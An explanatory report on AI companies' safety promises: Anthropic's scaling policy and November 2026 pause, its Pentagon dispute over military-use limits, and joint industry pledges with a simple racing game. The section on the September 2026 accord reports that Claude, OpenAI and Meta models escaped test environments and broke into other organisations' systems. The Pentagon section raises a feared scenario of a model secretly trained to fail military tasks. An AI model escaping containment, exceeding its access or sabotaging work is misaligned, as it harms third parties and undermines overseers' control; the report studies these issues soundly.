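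*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. If Anthropic's models had not yet passed the threshold, later ones probably would soon.

Under version 2, a model this capable would probably have required ASL-4 safeguards, and without them Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the exception for rivals. Under version 3, passing the threshold requires only outside review and a list of internal measures, such as keeping records of all important development work. Anthropic still chose the more reassuring wording for the public in August, so reducing the consequences of an honest report does not seem to have been enough to make the company fully candid.

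The evaluators' access raises q, the chance that somebody notices a breach, more than anything else Anthropic has done. But the public still depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, explaining that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know how much is missing.

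Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help rivals and worsen the race it worries about. But an outsider would hear the same explanation if the evidence were merely embarrassing. By the end of November, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also had what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". Anthropic invited them all, and no law required it to keep them.

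### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted the first proposal immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

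In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thinks such gestures work. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a responsible practice at Anthropic attracts good candidates and sometimes customers, and other companies copy it to compete. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

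The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports Amodei. But companies can also copy the withdrawal of a promise, and Williams and Freund feared that others would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superhuman AI to lead the race on safety, which encourages others to join both races. He argues that this is a bad trade if the best safety practice in the industry is still inadequate. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. He adds that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in front, which somewhat weakens the case for leading.

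In the second essay, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to slow frontier development as a whole. To slow development, he favoured blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February 2026, except that it would bind every developer. He still rejected a complete halt, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

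### The pause of November 2026

The essay also announced that Anthropic was slowing down. Several headlines described a six-week pause in releasing its next model, but Amodei described separate measures with different conditions:

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to training | The first and largest stage of training for the next frontier model | After at least six weeks, in January 2027, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
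| Pause in general releases | New frontier models, with some launches put back | When Anthropic has improved the filters that detect misuse |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model, during further testing | When Anthropic has strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Waiting period, as a trial | Use of each model that advances the frontier in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

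*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models customers already had were not affected. The pause in releases has no end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause applies only to "general" releases, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected partners first, as it had done before.

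Anthropic's trial waiting period is short, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested the law might require before developers use a much more powerful model to build the next one. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, a shift large enough that outsiders may eventually notice it.

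Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But nobody outside the company could have known that training was due to begin in November, so the public has to take Anthropic's word for the length of the delay. The embedded evaluators may be able to check it.

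Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, it does not support the fear that shareholders would immediately punish a company for slowing down.

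Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The policy did not require it either, because version 3.0 obliges Anthropic to wait only when it is clearly ahead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. Like the late launch of the first Claude, the pause shows something about what the company's leaders cared about at the time. It does little to deter them from skipping a pause next time, because Anthropic decides whether its own progress is satisfactory. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. People may disagree about whether six weeks is long enough, and Anthropic may still extend the pause in January.

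## Promises about military use: Google and Anthropic

Anthropic chose the start and length of its November pause. Nine months earlier, the American government had given it three days to drop a different promise, about what the military could do with Claude. Google made a broader promise about military work in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025 without being forced to.

### Google's list of refusals

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software, and many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and a few days later Pichai published AI principles for the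 company.

The principles included a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The wording also left Google considerable freedom to interpret it. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage helps soldiers choose targets, but Google could have argued that its principal purpose was to find vehicles. There is also no agreed list of international norms on surveillance.

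At first, Google gave up little revenue by keeping its promise. The Maven contract was worth at least $9 million, though Google's managers hoped for much more later. Google's parent company took in about $137 billion in 2018. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

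The main penalty for breaking the promise would have come from Google's own staff, and that penalty shrank. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The gain from military work had also grown. In 2022 the Pentagon made Google one of four companies that could compete for up to $9 billion of cloud work. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024.

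On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained in a blog post that billions of people now used AI and that countries were competing to lead in it. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. The new principles still include human oversight, international law and human rights, but they don't list anything Google will refuse to build.

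Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticised the change. Parul Koul, a Google engineer who led a union of its workers, objected that the company had not consulted its employees or the public. But employees did not protest on the scale they had in 2018. Google's parent company lost about 7 per cent of its market value the next day, much more likely because of disappointing cloud sales and heavy spending plans than because of the change.

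Removing the list shows how little the list bound Google once military work became attractive, though it does not show that Google went on to build weapons. Google had written that the list "may evolve", and nobody outside the company had any right to block a change.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in one of the lawsuits that followed. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

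In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

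Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. As of September, no other American company had received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

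The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the journalist Barbara Booth reported that Anthropic's revenue was then running at nearly $20 billion a year, so the contract made up about half of one per cent of revenue each year. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and a loss of even $2 billion would have been about a tenth of that annual rate.

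More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to make the threatened losses look large, but the government did not rebut its estimate. In the keeping condition, the gain from giving in had been perhaps $100 million a year, and Hegseth's ultimatum raised it to billions.

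### What the competitors accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had just accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to Axios. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

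OpenAI's limits relied largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids adds little, and it may weaken if the law or policy changes. In a leaked internal post, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Amodei (2026) apologised for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* and said the post did not reflect his considered views.

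### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic is unelected, whereas Americans elect the people who command the armed forces, and Congress decides what those forces may lawfully do. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If he understood them correctly, it is easy to see why he objected, since commanders would not want to call a software company during an attack.

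The department also argued that the limits were unnecessary. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then cannot be sure what its tools will do. This is a version of the hold-up problem, since a department that has built its systems around Claude depends on how Anthropic reads the contract.

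Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the military. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it said that its exceptions concerned broad kinds of use and, as far as it knew, had never affected a mission. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have reduced the risk of hold-up.

Anthropic also answered that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. For example, agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers. An AI system might be able to study everyone in those records, which a few analysts could never do. If the department had no wish to do this, it would have given up little by promising so in writing, though it may have feared that every other supplier would then ask for its own limits.

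The government also argued that a company with strong objections might secretly train a future version of Claude to fail at some military task. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each new version. She also noted that this fear did not depend on the contract's terms, so Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting them. Michael had also written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

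The government has a good case for buying its AI from someone else, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But that case does not justify requiring a company that makes boots for the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
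| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 review of supply risks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The government won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | The department had enough support for seeing Claude as a security risk |
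| Next step | The government's appeal was still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use on Pentagon work, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

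In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and neglected what Congress had written about the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending in early December.

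The outcome matters for other companies' promises too. If the government can lawfully exclude a supplier for keeping a limit, every supplier with a similar limit has more to gain by dropping its own.

### A web page and a contract

Google could delete its list without asking anyone. Anthropic's exceptions were terms of use that the Pentagon's suppliers of Claude had accepted, so the department could not remove them without Anthropic's agreement. Once the press reported the dispute, outsiders could see whether Anthropic agreed or refused.

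However, the contract gave no rights to the Americans it was supposed to protect from surveillance. They were not parties to it, so they could not have sued to keep the exception if Anthropic had given in. Anthropic also could not easily tell whether the military was respecting the contract's terms, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic could therefore promise not to permit mass surveillance with much more confidence than it could promise that none would happen.

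### What the refusal revealed

A refusal that risks billions is a costly signal, but a less principled company might also have refused if it expected to gain customers and staff. On 28 February, the day after the break, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American app store, according to Booth. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that its stand appealed to the people it wanted to hire. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic was using the negotiations for "public relations".

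Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company holds such limits on principle, and that a principled company would refuse the Pentagon nine times in ten. If a purely commercial company would refuse one time in ten, a refusal raises the outsider's estimate that the company is principled to 90 per cent. If the commercial company would refuse six times in ten because it hopes to win staff and customers, the estimate rises only to 60 per cent.

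Anthropic's case is probably closer to the first. Nobody could have counted on the jump in downloads, and businesses, which matter more to Anthropic than users of its free app, were worried about being associated with the company. But Anthropic also believed from the start that the designation was unlawful and would not affect most of its customers, so it may have expected to lose much less than the government threatened.

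Rewards from staff and customers make the refusal weaker evidence of principle, but they also give Anthropic a reason to refuse again. Its public vow that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position gives it another reason, because backing down would be embarrassing. These incentives would do less to stop Anthropic from accepting looser wording in a contract that nobody outside had heard of.

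The refusal also does not show that Anthropic will keep all its promises. On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, the company's new scaling policy took effect without the old general commitment to pause. The two exceptions were easier to keep in one respect, because everyone could see that giving in would mean signing a contract that allowed the two uses. Outsiders would have found it harder to tell that a pause was due.

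Even the two exceptions may not be equally durable. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better models would not change that. Its stated objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's models are not reliable enough, so it could one day allow them without contradicting anything it said in February.

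## Joint pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's refusal was riskier because its competitors accepted the terms it had turned down. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier to switch to. A company therefore has a reason to make promises jointly with its competitors. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it turned some of its own safety promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

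Companies also have less admirable reasons to make joint pledges. A pledge can improve the reputation of members that do nothing, and it can persuade politicians that a law is unnecessary. A pledge that nobody enforces may appeal most to companies with something to hide, as the chemical industry's code did.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose companies A and B are developing similar AI models, and each can be careful or fast. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

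| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore gains 1 by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both were careful.

Now suppose both companies sign a pledge to be careful. If a company loses nothing by breaking the pledge, the payoffs don't change, and both still go fast. The pledge would matter only to a company with a conscience or a reputation to protect, neither of which is in the table.

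A penalty of 1 for going fast removes the temptation to do so. A fast company then gets 3 against a careful competitor and 0 against a fast one, the same as it would get by being careful. With any larger penalty, being careful is the better choice whatever the other company does. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the keeping condition requires a penalty of at least 2.

Both companies should welcome such a penalty, because as long as both are careful, neither is penalized and each gets 3 instead of 1. So a company can sincerely ask for a law that restricts it while refusing to accept the same restriction alone.

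The problem is easier if going fast against a careful competitor brings only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a company they consider reckless. A company that expects its competitor to be careful then prefers to be careful too, since 3 is more than 2. But if it expects its competitor to go fast, it will also go fast, since 1 is more than 0. Both companies will therefore be careful without a penalty if each is confident enough that the other will be. If p is the chance that the competitor will be careful, being careful is worth 3p and going fast is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so being careful is better when p is more than one half.

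This confidence is harder to achieve in a larger group. Suppose a careful company gets its payoff of 3 only if all the others are careful too. With five competitors, each must be about 87 per cent likely to be careful for there to be an even chance that all of them are. With 15, each must be over 95 per cent likely.

A pledge may not provide the missing confidence, for a reason the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A company that intends to go fast gets 2 if its competitor is careful and 1 if its competitor is not, so it will sign the pledge to encourage its competitor to be careful. Even in the easier game, therefore, companies need some evidence of what the others are doing.

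### What a penalty adds to a voluntary pledge

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models a more elaborate race, in which many developers compete to be the first to dominate some area of AI. Safety precautions slow a developer down, and skipping them risks a disaster that would destroy its gains. The model is evolutionary, meaning that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

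"Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development" models a race between AI developers. In the model, punishing every developer who skips precautions can do harm, because where the risk of disaster is low, society may be better off with the faster progress that punishment prevents. The paper then considers letting developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, and punishing only those who sign and break it. This led to good outcomes for society in every version of a short race that the paper considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the punishment.

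The two-company game suggests why a company would sign an agreement with a penalty of 1.5 that takes effect only if both companies sign. Signing can raise A's payoff and cannot lower it. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing too and 1 by staying out. If B does not sign, there is no agreement and A gets 1 either way.

The favourable result depends on the penalty, so it gives little support to pledges without one. Someone must also be able to detect a breach and be willing to punish it. Han and colleagues modelled a short race and did not test their theory on real companies. Real companies may also face competitors that will never sign a pledge.

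AI companies have made three prominent joint pledges to governments, and none of them came with a penalty.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main duties | Test models, protect them from theft, and report on them | Set danger thresholds, publish a safety framework, and stop if the risks stay too high | Set up controls, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check them |
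| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None at first, later December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An auditor that the company hires |
| Agreed penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

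- to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect unreleased model weights
- to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to do research on risks to society
- to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

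At first, the pledge covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore have released a new model that the pledge did not cover. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. They set no dates for meeting the individual commitments, and the White House created no system for monitoring them.

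Wang, Huang and colleagues did some of this monitoring themselves for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the pledge's wording. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company a point for each item that its publications showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

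The average company earned just over half the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, Anthropic had 24, and Apple came last with 4. The scorers initially disagreed often, so a one-point gap between two companies means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for those disagreements to explain.

| What companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | All 16 companies |
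| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92 per cent of possible points |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34 per cent of possible points |
| Protect model weights | 17 per cent of possible points |
| Test for all the dangers named in the pledge | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | Anthropic |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | No company |

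The companies did best on the promises that required the least sacrifice. For example, a company that reports what its model can do also advertises the model. The score for AI-generated sound and images is high partly because companies that made no models that generate them got the points automatically.

Protecting model weights is expensive, and outsiders can't see whether a company has done it, so the keeping condition predicts a poor result. But the score of 17 per cent may exaggerate how bad the companies' security was. Publishing details of a company's defences may help thieves, and the signatories had not promised to do so. Of the 11 companies that scored zero, some hardly developed models, and Meta gave away the weights of its main models.

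Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could score only what companies disclosed. A zero means they found too little public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise privately. A score can also be too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some sexual exploitation of children.

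The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. The seven original signatories earned 69 per cent of the points on average, and the eight that joined in September earned about 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven were already doing more of what the pledge required. Unlike the studies of Responsible Care, this one didn't score any non-members for comparison.

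They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a pledge, stating what they did for each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken without the pledge. The second part would be hard to verify, but companies would at least have to say whether they had promised anything new.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge, also signed. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

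Each company promised to assess the dangers of its most advanced models and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Finally, it agreed to publish a safety framework explaining these measures before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

This deadline was the easiest part of the pledge to check, because anyone could look for the document on a company's website. In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks:

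| Signed in | On METR's list | Not on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Google's came out just days before. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests that they acted because of the deadline. Some of the companies without frameworks were not building models near the frontier and may have thought they had little to write about. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which were competing with the larger developers.

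xAI's document was only a draft, and it applied to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months and missed that date too, finally publishing it in August 2025. Neither the late companies nor the missing ones faced a formal penalty.

Writing a framework takes a company little effort, especially when it can copy the structure of someone else's. Keeping the promise to stop demands much more. That promise is also harder to check, because each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them. The Seoul commitments also let companies withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details.

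### Moving the goalposts

In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

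It is hard to say whether any of them broke the Seoul pledge by doing so, because a company could rewrite its own framework, tolerate a risk it had once called intolerable, and argue that it was still following the framework. The pledge therefore had the same weakness as Anthropic's scaling policy, even though 20 companies had signed it.

Some companies also made their safeguards depend on what others did. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is a reasonable precaution for a company that fears being the only careful one. But if every company adopts it, a single careless developer can give all the others a reason to weaken their safeguards.

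For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They used mainly public material, along with a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none of the three answered the survey.

These companies may have lost some credit for safety work they did not disclose. The institute also has a strong view, since it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Its panel included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who shares many of its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that publish their model weights, because customers can add the controls they need themselves. These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing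 old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

The grades cover much more than broken promises. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers named it among the companies that had weakened their commitments. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was influencing discussions inside companies. He said more than half of them had answered the survey, though hardly any had been interested at first.

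### The accord of September 2026

The third pledge followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases of models getting out of their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

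On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not a reference to machines cleverer than people. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

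Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the short text. It commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also has to ensure that they do not enter computer systems "in unintended ways".
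2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord gives the outside auditor the narrow task of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a company decides to review one in every thousand tasks that its models carry out, an auditor could confirm that it does so without asking whether that is enough. Auditors of chemical companies had the same problem when they certified procedures but pollution did not discernibly fall.

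The four layers also do not require publication of the auditor's findings. The reports go to the board committee, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. In Seoul, the companies had promised to stop developing or releasing a model under certain conditions, but they did not repeat that promise this time.

One of the new duties is easier for outsiders to check. If a company's model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may notice and has a strong reason to complain. Hiding such a breach is riskier for the company than hiding an inadequate test, because it depends on the victim missing the breach or keeping quiet.

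*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but lacked the power to make the company act. The accord requires companies to "empower" their internal teams. The original signatories had promised in 2023 to empower their trust and safety teams, but Wang and colleagues found enough evidence of this at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection. Repeating the promise will not help unless outsiders can tell whether a team can delay a product.

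### Auditors by the end of the year

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

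These dates make the pledge easier to check, because journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But a company can meet every deadline before anyone has examined a model, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies that already have safety teams and outside evaluators also need to do little to meet the deadlines. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

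It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no means of enforcing it. When the companies agreed on the dates, a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the accord "nonbinding".

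A government can make a voluntary pledge more credible by threatening to pass a law if companies break it. That threat was weak in autumn 2026 because Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. On the day of the signing, he promised he would "never stifle" the technology. A company that broke its pledge could reasonably expect that no federal law would follow soon.

The administration can punish a company without a new law, as the Pentagon had shown in its dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the task force's vice chairs. Companies may therefore hesitate to embarrass the task force by ignoring its dates. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time. Earlier in the year, officials had used it to try to make Anthropic drop two restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

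*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". Nuclear operators police each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The AI companies agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards, but not to inspect one another. They would also find inspections harder to accept than nuclear operators did, because a competitor's inspector might learn how to build a better model.

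The companies do have some reason to care about one another's conduct, because a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them, as the nuclear companies feared after Three Mile Island. If they were in the easier of the two games, six companies could also build enough confidence in one another more easily than 16 or 20 could. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, apparently believes they are in that game. Duball quotes him as saying there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

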